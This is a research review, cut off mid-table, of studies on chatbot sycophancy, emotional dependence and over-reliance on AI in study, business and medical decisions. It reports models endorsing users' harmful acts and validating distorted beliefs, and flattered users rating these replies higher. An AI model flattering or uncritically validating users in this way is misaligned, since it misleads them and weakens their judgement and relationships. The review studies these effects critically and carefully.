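Before experimenting on people, Cheng and colleagues measured how sycophantic 11 models were. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum on everyday conflicts, and 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, another model sorted each reply by whether it openly endorsed the user's action, openly declined to endorse it, or did neither. The endorsement rate is the share of replies that endorsed the action, leaving out those that did neither.

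The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts and sided with 51% of the Reddit writers, all of whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On the advice requests, the models affirmed users more than twice as often as humans did, with a rate 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39%. The headline result, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", is also a gap in percentage points.

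Most replies to the advice requests took no open stand, so the rate excludes them. Cheng and colleagues gave the full counts in an earlier version of the paper. GPT-4o openly endorsed the user's action in 19% of all its replies, compared with 12% for humans. It openly declined to endorse the action in 2%, compared with 19% for humans. The other ten models declined in 2% to 7%. The models therefore differed from the human advisers mainly in how rarely they told people they were wrong. The human replies came from newspaper-style advice columnists and popular Reddit comments, and a friend might be gentler than either. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

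### Discussing a real quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the first two, participants imagined they had caused one of four conflicts, such as announcing a pregnancy at the home of a relative who had just miscarried. They read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

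In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and turned away 881 who couldn't recall a quarrel very similar to the researchers' examples. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, the other as unreasonable and unjustified, and both were told to stay polite and empathetic. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as ordinary commercial assistants did.

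Participants then rated themselves on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how the average rating differed between people who got the sycophantic version and people who got the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, stated author varied | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
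| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people already had firm views about them. Willingness to repair combined three statements, about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing one's own behaviour. These statements measure intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. But the messages they wrote to the other person showed the same pattern, with 75% of those given the critical version apologising or admitting fault, compared with 50% of those given the sycophantic one.

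Participants in the live chat also rated the sycophantic version's answers higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. If people act on that inclination, those whom a chatbot flatters will return to it and be flattered again.

These comparisons can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. A participant who was told she was wrong to leave her sister off a guest list might become more willing to apologise, even if a sycophantic reply would not have changed how she felt. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because participants often read replies meant to be neutral as approval. The experiments do show that the choice between flattering and critical replies matters.

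### The case that anyone can be affected

Most reports of harm from sycophancy have involved people who were already vulnerable, such as those prone to delusions. But Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible". If they are right, looking for the groups most at risk could distract from a problem that affects nearly all users.

The evidence for this is strong in one respect. The participants were ordinary adults discussing fairly minor quarrels, and the effects were too large to have come from a small vulnerable minority. Nobody can move more than six points on a seven-point scale, so for the average to differ by 1.04 points in the live chat, the version participants got must have affected at least 17% of them. If it moved nobody by more than two points, it must have affected at least half.

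Participants who believed that an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower than those who believed a person had, but the reply changed their judgement of the conflict just as much. A warm tone made no detectable difference to these judgements. The effects barely changed when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, personality and experience with AI.

The age adjustment in this last result checks whether an age imbalance between the two groups could explain the average effect. It doesn't show whether sycophancy affects a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old equally. To find that out, researchers have to test whether age is a moderator, by comparing the size of the effect at different ages.

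### The moderators Cheng and colleagues found

Cheng and colleagues also ran those tests and found a few differences between people. In the first experiment, sycophancy did more to convince people that they were in the right if they had a positive attitude to AI. In the second, it had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. But that perception is partly a reaction to the reply, so it may not help predict who is at risk.

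The earlier version of the paper lists all 12 moderators that passed the usual significance threshold in the first and third experiments, before correction for the number of tests. Testing about 20 traits against six outcomes in two experiments would produce about that many by chance alone. After correction, only attitude to AI remained significant, and only for how much participants felt in the right in the imagined conflicts.

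Attitude to AI may still deserve more attention than the other traits. In both experiments, each extra point on the attitude scale was associated with a further drop of about 0.2 points in willingness to repair the conflict. Neither result remained significant after the correction, but two results for the same trait, in the same direction and of nearly the same size, are less likely to be a fluke than unrelated results. If the effect is real, enthusiasm for AI would raise both use and susceptibility.

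The list of traits doesn't include income, education, loneliness, mental health or access to care, so the finding that few traits mattered is not evidence about whether poorer or more isolated people are more susceptible.

### Why "no moderator found" doesn't mean equal effects

Even for the traits that Cheng and colleagues did test, the experiments were too small to show that the effects were equal across groups. Estimating an average effect uses the whole sample, but comparing two groups means estimating the effect separately in each, with fewer people, and subtracting one uncertain estimate from the other. If the groups are the same size, the difference is twice as uncertain as the average effect. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself.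 Detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many.

In the live chat, willingness to repair fell by 0.49 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75). Given how much participants' answers varied, a study would need about 480 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of that size. If the true fall were about 0.61 points among women and 0.37 among men, detecting that difference with the same reliability would take about 7,600 people.

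The problem is worse for smaller groups. The live chat included 619 participants who identified as White and 119 who identified as Black. By the same rough calculation, the difference in effect between them would have a margin of error of about 0.75 points, which is larger than the average effect. Sycophancy could have reduced Black participants' willingness to repair a quarrel twice as much as White participants', and the experiment would probably not have detected the difference. It could also have missed a smaller effect among Black participants.

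To show that two groups respond about equally, researchers must set in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then show that the whole margin of error lies within that limit. With 800 participants, they could rule out only very large differences.

The experiments therefore support the claim that sycophancy affects many ordinary people, but they don't establish whether it affects some groups much more than others. Even if it affected all groups equally, the harm wouldn't necessarily be equal, because people with few friends have more to lose from a quarrel they don't repair.

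### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone confides in a sycophantic assistant week after week, which a single conversation can't show. This was the largest of five studies, which they ran between January and April 2026. They recruited American adults to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. Participants either had no chatbot or had 12 conversations over three weeks with one of three versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the challenging version questioned them, and the neutral version set out several perspectives without taking a side.

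Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral version of the chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues' design lacked. Because models tend to validate users even without being told to, a second model removed any remaining approval from the neutral version's replies. Participants chose from 16 topics about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Sycophancy is most likely to matter on such topics, so the results may overstate its effect across a more ordinary mix of conversations. On the other hand, the chatbots kept no memory between conversations, unlike many commercial assistants.

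Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one. They averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect. The effect is small for any one person, but it could add up across hundreds of millions of users.

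The result for social satisfaction is also less certain than the study's main results, because Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. One of their four primary outcomes differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. People's inclination to ask the chatbot for personal advice came 0.37 points closer to their inclination to ask friends and family. The groups did not differ significantly in how understood they felt by other people, in their intellectual humility or in how favourably they rated themselves against the average person.

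People who used the sycophantic version didn't spend less time with others, but they seem to have enjoyed that time less. Participants who used the neutral version felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic version, the gap was 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. That estimate is less certain than the difference itself, because they randomly assigned which chatbot people used but not how understood people felt. They also considered whether the chatbot had turned people against those they had quarrelled with, but in a separate experiment with 1,099 participants, one conversation with the sycophantic version didn't make people blame the other person more.

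The comparison was with a neutral chatbot, so it doesn't show that people became less satisfied than they would have been without AI.

### Choosing to be agreed with

Even when people can change an assistant's settings, they may still choose flattery after trying the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and then pick one to continue with. The sycophantic version was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

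This makes it doubtful that letting people choose a style would protect them. However, each conversation lasted only three turns, and people might choose differently after months of flattery. Nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other versions. Knowing who they were would help predict which groups end up with the most sycophantic assistants, but Ibrahim and colleagues report only that the preference didn't depend significantly on the topic or on which version came first.

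### Whether isolated people were affected more

Ibrahim and colleagues looked for people who were especially susceptible. In the three-week study, the strength of a person's social network, their agreeableness and their earlier trust in AI advice didn't significantly change the effect on any primary outcome. In a shorter study, people who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to be understood by a friend, partner or relative, and this effect didn't vary significantly with how close they were to that person. They conclude that sycophancy can have lasting effects "even on the median user", which supports Cheng and colleagues' view.

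The result for social networks is the most relevant, because the Elon survey found that less sociable users of AI companions were more attached to AI. This result counts against the idea that only isolated people are affected. But the tests covered the primary outcomes, which don't include social satisfaction, so they don't show whether isolated people lost more of it than others did.

Sample size is a problem here too. Four equal groups would have about 340 people each. If half the people in each group had weak social networks, the study would have had a good chance of detecting a difference between the two halves only if that difference was about twice as large as the overall effect on satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues call for more research on whom sycophancy affects and under what conditions.

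### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

Neither set of experiments measured emotional dependence directly. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did, in a four-week trial with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and talked about whatever they liked, personal matters or non-personal ones. This made nine conditions of about 109 people each. The four outcomes were loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

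Accounts of the results differ because the paper changed. The first version, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though the advantage faded among heavy users. It also reported that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence. The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that the researchers detected "no significant effects" from the experimental conditions. The revised result is the one to rely on, and summaries based on the first version describe benefits of voice that the researchers no longer report.

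Finding no significant effects doesn't show that the format of a chatbot is harmless or irrelevant. Each way of communicating had about 327 users, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Everybody in the trial also had a chatbot, so if all nine versions had made people lonelier by the same amount, comparing them would not have detected it.

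### Time spent with the chatbot

The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This doesn't show that the chatbot caused those outcomes, because Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the format and type of conversation but let participants decide how long to talk.

Suppose a man's marriage breaks down in the second week. He talks to the chatbot for an hour each night, sees fewer friends and finishes the month lonelier than he began. He would add to the correlation even if the chatbot had no effect on him, or helped a little. Adjusting for his initial loneliness wouldn't fix this, because his marriage broke down later. But the chatbot may also have made him lonelier by taking up evenings he could have spent with friends. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, for example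 by giving some participants a daily limit.

### Which participants became more dependent

Participants who trusted the chatbot more, or were more drawn to it socially, were more emotionally dependent on it and had more problematic use. The first version of the paper also reported that people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end of the trial. Older participants tended to be more dependent on the chatbot at that point, and women were socialising somewhat less than men.

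The result for age is surprising because adults aged 65 and over are far less likely than young adults to seek emotional support from chatbots. If it holds up, older people would be more susceptible although they are less exposed, and surveys that measure only use would understate their risk.

However, none of these traits is a moderator in the strict sense, which would mean that it changed how much effect the chatbot had. They only predict who had worse scores at the end. Someone who attaches easily to others might have become lonelier that month without a chatbot, and the trial had no chatbot-free group for comparison. Similarly, people who start a month lonely are likely to end it lonely whatever they do in between. Trust could also be a result of dependence rather than a cause, because a person who comes to depend on a chatbot has reason to think well of it.

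The evidence that trusting people are more susceptible is suggestive at best, but it is stronger than the evidence for any difference by ethnicity or gender. A positive attitude to AI strengthened one effect of sycophancy in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, and trust in the chatbot was associated with dependence in the four-week trial. But earlier trust in AI advice made no significant difference in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

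### Why the trials say little about the heaviest users

Participants in the four-week trial used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total. The researchers had asked for five minutes a day. "Heavier use" in this trial therefore mostly means more than a few minutes a day, so its correlation with worse outcomes doesn't necessarily apply to people who use chatbots for hours a day.

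Most participants (71.5%) had also never used a companion chatbot. About 280 had, or about 31 in each condition. People who already rely on a chatbot for company may respond differently from people who talk to one because a study asks them to. The first group may have sought it out because they were lonely, or kept using it because it helped.

Severe dependence is also too rare for a trial of this size to detect reliably. If heightened attachment were as common among the 981 participants as OpenAI estimated it to be among ChatGPT users, only one or two of them would show signs of it. The trial could have found a modest shift in the average score, but not a large harm confined to a few people.

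Other trials have the same limits. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had 12 conversations in three weeks, and we don't know whether the effects would grow or level off over months. Participants' mood was no better or worse with the sycophantic version than with the others. Ibrahim and colleagues note that other trials of similar length also found little difference in emotional well-being. They cite one by Luettgau and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, in which people were quick to act on an AI's advice about personal matters but their well-being didn't improve as a result.

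Researchers would learn more about the people most at risk from a longer trial with heavier use, but they can't ethically assign someone in distress to months of long conversations with a chatbot built to agree with them. They could more easily recruit people who already use a chatbot for hours a day and randomly give some of them a less sycophantic version or help in cutting down. If those people became less lonely or dependent than the rest, that would be much stronger evidence of harm than a correlation with time spent.

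## Experiments on over-reliance in study, work and health decisions

Over-reliance is easier to test than emotional dependence, because researchers can check whether a sum or a diagnosis is right. They mainly use two methods. The first is to compare what people do when the assistant is right with what they do when it is wrong, which detects misplaced acceptance. People who rely on it sensibly will accept the good advice and reject most of the bad. The second is to let people practise with the assistant and then test them without it, which detects skills they have lost or never learned. Both methods need a comparison group without the assistant, since people also make mistakes unaided.

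### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then sat a closed-book exam on very similar ones.

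The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot built on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also gave it the right answers and a list of common mistakes.

| Help during practice | Average practice score | Average exam score, without AI |
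|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with students who had a textbook, those who used GPT Base scored about 50% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students who used GPT Tutor, the guarded version, scored more than twice as high in practice, with no detectable difference on the exam. The guarded version therefore prevented most of the harm but did not detectably improve learning.

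GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, estimates how the chatbot's accuracy on each practice problem affected students' scores. Students using GPT Base would score about 36 points higher than students with only a textbook on problems it always got right, and about nine points lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Many students evidently copied wrong answers to problems that some of them could have solved.

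These wrong answers don't seem to have taught students false methods. The loss on the exam was about the same whether or not GPT Base had reasoned wrongly on the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and missed out on practice. Students mostly asked it for the answer or pasted in the question, which supports this conclusion. Current models would get nearly all of these problems right, which would improve practice scores but wouldn't give students any more practice.

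Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. This is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether AI has harmed their thinking.

The exam came straight after practice, so the trial doesn't show how long the loss lasted. Practice scores also counted towards grades, which gave students an incentive to copy, as homework often does.

### Which students lost most

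Bastani and colleagues planned in advance to compare students by their previous grades, access to a private tutor and hours of study. The table gives the effect of each chatbot on exam scores, calculated from the study's estimates. The last column shows how much better students did with the guarded chatbot than with the other one.

| Students | GPT Base (points) | GPT Tutor (points) | Advantage of GPT Tutor (points) |
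|---|---|---|---|
| Lower previous grades | −4.2 | −1.4 | 2.8 |
| Higher previous grades | −6.8 | +0.5 | 7.3 |
| No private tutor | −6.5 | −1.3 | 5.2 |
| Private tutor | −4.8 | +0.1 | 4.9 |
| Fewer hours of self-study | −6.8 | −2.5 | 4.3 |
| More hours of self-study | −4.0 | +1.8 | 5.8 |

With GPT Base, every group did worse than similar students with a textbook. The differences between groups are small compared with their margins of error of roughly three to five points, and none is statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the trial gives no good evidence that weaker students lost more marks than stronger ones. But weaker students score lower to begin with, so the same loss is a larger share of their total.

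During practice, GPT Base helped weaker students more than stronger ones, and both chatbots narrowed the spread of scores within classes. On the exam, the spread was about the same as in classes without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the weaker students were catching up.

About three-quarters of the students in the trial had two parents with degrees, and 62% had a private tutor. The trial therefore can't show what happens to the poorest American teenagers, who are the most likely to do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot and may have nobody to explain what they missed.

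### Students who learned more with AI

An ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. The students took tests without AI immediately afterwards and again a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher on the first test, and part of the gain remained a week later. Students with better academic records tended to gain more.

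How students used AI seems to matter a great deal. The gain lasted among those who used it as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. On average, AI users spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information. In the Turkish trial, by contrast, students practised by solving problems, so those who had the chatbot solve them had little left to do.

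*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science and technology in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. These figures aren't broken down by income, but if poorer students are more likely to use AI as a shortcut, an assistant that raises average results could still widen the gap between poorer and richer students.

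In some trials, an adult supervises the AI to keep students from using it as a shortcut. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in British schools supervised an AI maths tutor called LearnLM and approved the vast majority of its messages unchanged. The trial didn't measure longer-term learning, and it provides little evidence about teenagers using an ordinary chatbot alone at home.

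### Business advice in Kenya

The clearest evidence that AI helps some people and harms others comes from small businesses. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 Kenyan owners of businesses such as poultry farms, fast-food outlets and computer shops. Half got an adviser built on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked, and the rest got a standard business guide. The researchers surveyed both groups about their revenues and profits over two months.

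On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But the researchers had planned to compare owners whose businesses were performing above the median before the trial with those whose businesses were below it. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser lowered the weaker businesses' performance by nearly 10% and may have raised the stronger ones' by over 15%.

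The loss among weaker performers is more certain than the gain among stronger performers. The working paper estimated the loss at 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.15) and the gain at 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38), so only the gain's interval includes zero. The difference between the groups was also statistically significant. It was easier to detect than most differences between groups because the effects ran in opposite directions, which made the gap larger than either effect.

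Otis and colleagues found no such difference between men and women, or between owners who had used ChatGPT before and those who hadn't. The median participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. "Weaker performers" therefore means people whose businesses earned less, and many of them were well educated.

### Choosing among suggestions

Weaker and stronger performers asked the adviser similar questions and got similar answers, averaging about 24 suggestions per owner. A program the researchers trained to guess an owner's group from their messages did no better than chance. The groups differed in which suggestions they acted on. Among weaker performers without the adviser, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Stronger performers made more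 specific changes, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

The same advice can help one business owner and hurt another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser makes ten suggestions, of which four would each raise profits by 5% and six would each lower them by 5%. An owner who recognises and adopts two of the good ones gains about 10%, while an owner who picks two at random loses about 2% on average. If the bad suggestions are also the easiest to carry out, as cutting prices is, the second owner will probably lose more.

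Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger performers' better judgement. This fits the results, but they arrived at it by exploring the data afterwards. In an earlier draft, they concluded instead that weaker performers did worse because they asked about harder problems. Money could also have played a part. An owner needs gaming accessories, or the cash to buy them, before renting them out, whereas anyone can cut prices. If it did, better judgement alone would have helped the weaker performers less.

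### Medical decisions in Britain

Good advice can also fail to reach the person who needs it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants said what kind of care they needed, from self-care at home to an ambulance, and which conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

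The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 35% | Under 35% | Under 35% |
| Model alone chose the right kind of care | 65% | 49% | 56% |
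| Participant chose the right kind of care | Under 45% | Under 45% | Under 45% |

Participants therefore missed out on much of the models' knowledge, for two reasons. First, they often left out symptoms, and the models didn't always ask about them. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Second, participants often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

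The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of those without a chatbot would have. The groups were about equally good at choosing the right kind of care, and both tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

This differs from the Turkish students' over-reliance, because many participants ignored a correct suggestion. But over-reliance also includes depending on an assistant when another source would serve better, and ordinary searching worked better for naming conditions. The result weakens the case that chatbots improve health decisions for people who can't see a doctor, since most of them can search the web for free. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model might ask better questions. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether giving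 models better medical knowledge would help real users.

The trial provides little evidence about which people a chatbot helps or harms most. Bean and colleagues recorded participants' education, fluency in English, medical expertise and experience with chatbots, but their main results don't show whether the chatbots' effect varied with any of these traits. With 300 to 350 people in each group, they could have detected only a large difference. People who struggle to describe their symptoms could plausibly get worse advice, since less fluent requests for writing help get somewhat worse replies. The participants also weren't ill, so the trial couldn't show how fear or pain affects what people tell a chatbot.

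### Why the least skilled sometimes gain most

Several experiments, including Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer-support agents, have found that AI helps the least skilled most. Otis and colleagues review trials of business writing in which AI similarly reduced the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Two differences in design probably explain much of the conflict between these results and those from Kenya and Turkey.

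One possible explanation is that results depend on whether people can use the output as it is. A support agent can send a suggested reply with few changes, so a beginner's messages become nearly as good as an expert's. A shop owner with two dozen ideas for raising profits has to decide which ones suit the shop, and may lack the judgement to do so. Otis and colleagues favour this explanation. The medical trial fits it too, because participants had to decide which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to believe.

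The other is whether researchers test people with or without the assistant. The Turkish trial did both, and the gap between weaker and stronger students narrowed only while they had the chatbot. A study that measures only assisted work can't show whether beginners have become more skilled or are just passing on the assistant's answers. The difference may not matter to an employer as long as the assistant is available and usually right, but it matters to a student who will sit an exam without it and to anyone who has to notice its mistakes.

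No study has directly tested either explanation. The studies involved different people, countries and kinds of work, any of which could explain the different results. A better study would randomly assign similar people to a narrow or an open-ended task, with or without AI, and then test them all without it.

### Whether remedies widen the gaps

One remedy for over-reliance is to make people think before they accept an assistant's answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues tested features that do this, called cognitive forcing functions, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using a system that recommended decisions. The features reduced over-reliance more than explaining the recommendations did, but they helped most among people high in "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

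This suggests that prompting people to think could reduce over-reliance on average while widening the gap between people. Someone who likes puzzles may engage with the prompt, while someone tired after a late shift may click through it. Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, differs from education or income, so the result doesn't show that such prompts favour richer people. The study also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. Companies that want people to keep using their assistants therefore have a reason not to add such prompts, and users who can switch them off may do so.

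GPT Tutor, a more recent remedy, differs from earlier ones by withholding the answer, so students can't click past it. In the Turkish trial, its advantage over GPT Base was 7.3 points among students with higher grades and 2.8 among those with lower grades. That would fit guardrails helping stronger students more, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the advantage was almost the same for students with and without a private tutor. It is too early to say whether tutors with guardrails widen gaps between students. At home, a student who wants the answer can also open an ordinary chatbot.

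Otis and colleagues recommend tighter guardrails for weaker performers. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, their account of the Kenyan trial in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they also suggest giving the assistant more information about each business so that it can filter out generic advice. This might help weaker performers most, because it would leave less to the owner's judgement. But they haven't tested it. The owner would also have to supply the information, and people in the medical trial often left out details that mattered.

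Human supervision could help people who can't judge the advice themselves, as the tutors did in the British schools. But it is the most expensive remedy, and people who turn to a chatbot because they can't afford a tutor or a doctor are the least likely to have it.

Sometimes one person's reliance on AI harms someone else. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a trial by Alp Sungu, one of the researchers on the Turkish maths study, and others at the University of Pennsylvania, which followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey in 2025. The draft paper is titled "Generative AI Can Harm Teaching", and Sungu suspects that teachers were using AI to replace their own lesson plans and homework with worse ones. Guardrails on the students' chatbots wouldn't prevent this.

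## Conversation records, follow-up studies, clinical files and lawsuits

Experiments rarely include people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, but AI companies have records of their conversations, and psychiatrists treat some of these users.

### Emotional use among the heaviest users

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, had a language model check more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as loneliness, requests for support or the chatbot calling its user by a pet name. No human read the conversations. The researchers focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud, comparing a random sample of these voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

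Emotional cues were more common among power users, but they came mostly from a small minority. Of about 6,000 power users who mainly spoke English, most showed any given cue rarely or never. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Time spent is therefore a poor guide to who is emotionally involved. Most cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones.

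Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 users. Power users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and few people in either group did. Those who did showed more emotional cues in their conversations, which suggests the automated checks detect something real. However, only about 400 respondents had enough conversations in English for this comparison.

Most power users' emotional cues became less frequent or stayed about the same over the study, but a minority showed more of them. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in these users' lives caused the rise, because OpenAI knew too little about them and didn't collect basic details such as gender.

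### Age, gender and country

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, is OpenAI's largest study of its users. It sampled messages that adults with consumer accounts sent between May 2024 and July 2025, and had to infer gender from first names. Among users whose names suggested a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Users aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of the messages from people who had given their age, though younger people may be more willing to give it.

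By May 2025, ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. The poorest countries started from a very small base, so fast growth doesn't mean heavy use. A country's average income is also weak evidence of which of its citizens use ChatGPT, since the new users in a poor country could easily be its richest graduates.

An account may include a name, an age and a country, but it rarely includes ethnicity or income. Companies could guess these from names or postcodes, but they would often be wrong, and they could learn more by asking users. Phang and colleagues linked survey answers to the cues in the same people's conversations, and a similar survey that asked about income and ethnicity would provide much of the missing information.

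### Conversations that may weaken a user's judgement

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has looked for harm more directly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and messages to Claude. Another model graded each risk from none to severe.

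A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, most often because Claude had validated what the user already believed. Severe cases of the other two risks were rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

About 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. Both percentages are probably underestimates, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't go back and tell it.

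Sharma and colleagues also graded how vulnerable the user seemed. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate threat to the user's safety. The most common problems were isolation or troubled relationships, followed by poor mental health. Problems with money, housing and physical illness were less common. Conversations carried a risk more often when users were more vulnerable, more attached to Claude or more reliant on it. Most users with at least moderate reliance had some other support, but about a quarter had none or had rejected it.

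This is some of the best evidence that people in distress are at greater risk, but the same model rated both vulnerability and risk from the same conversation. People mostly reveal a crisis in personal conversations, where most of the risk also lies, so the subject may explain part of the association. The results may also not apply to poorer people, because Epoch AI found that only 6% of Claude's weekly US users had household incomes under $50,000.

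Among conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a distorted belief. The share was below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them had noticed. A company that relied on ratings to find harm would therefore miss the people who didn't know they had been misled.

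### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of each of three kinds of trouble. The last column of the table multiplies these shares by 800 million, the number of weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently given, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
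|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
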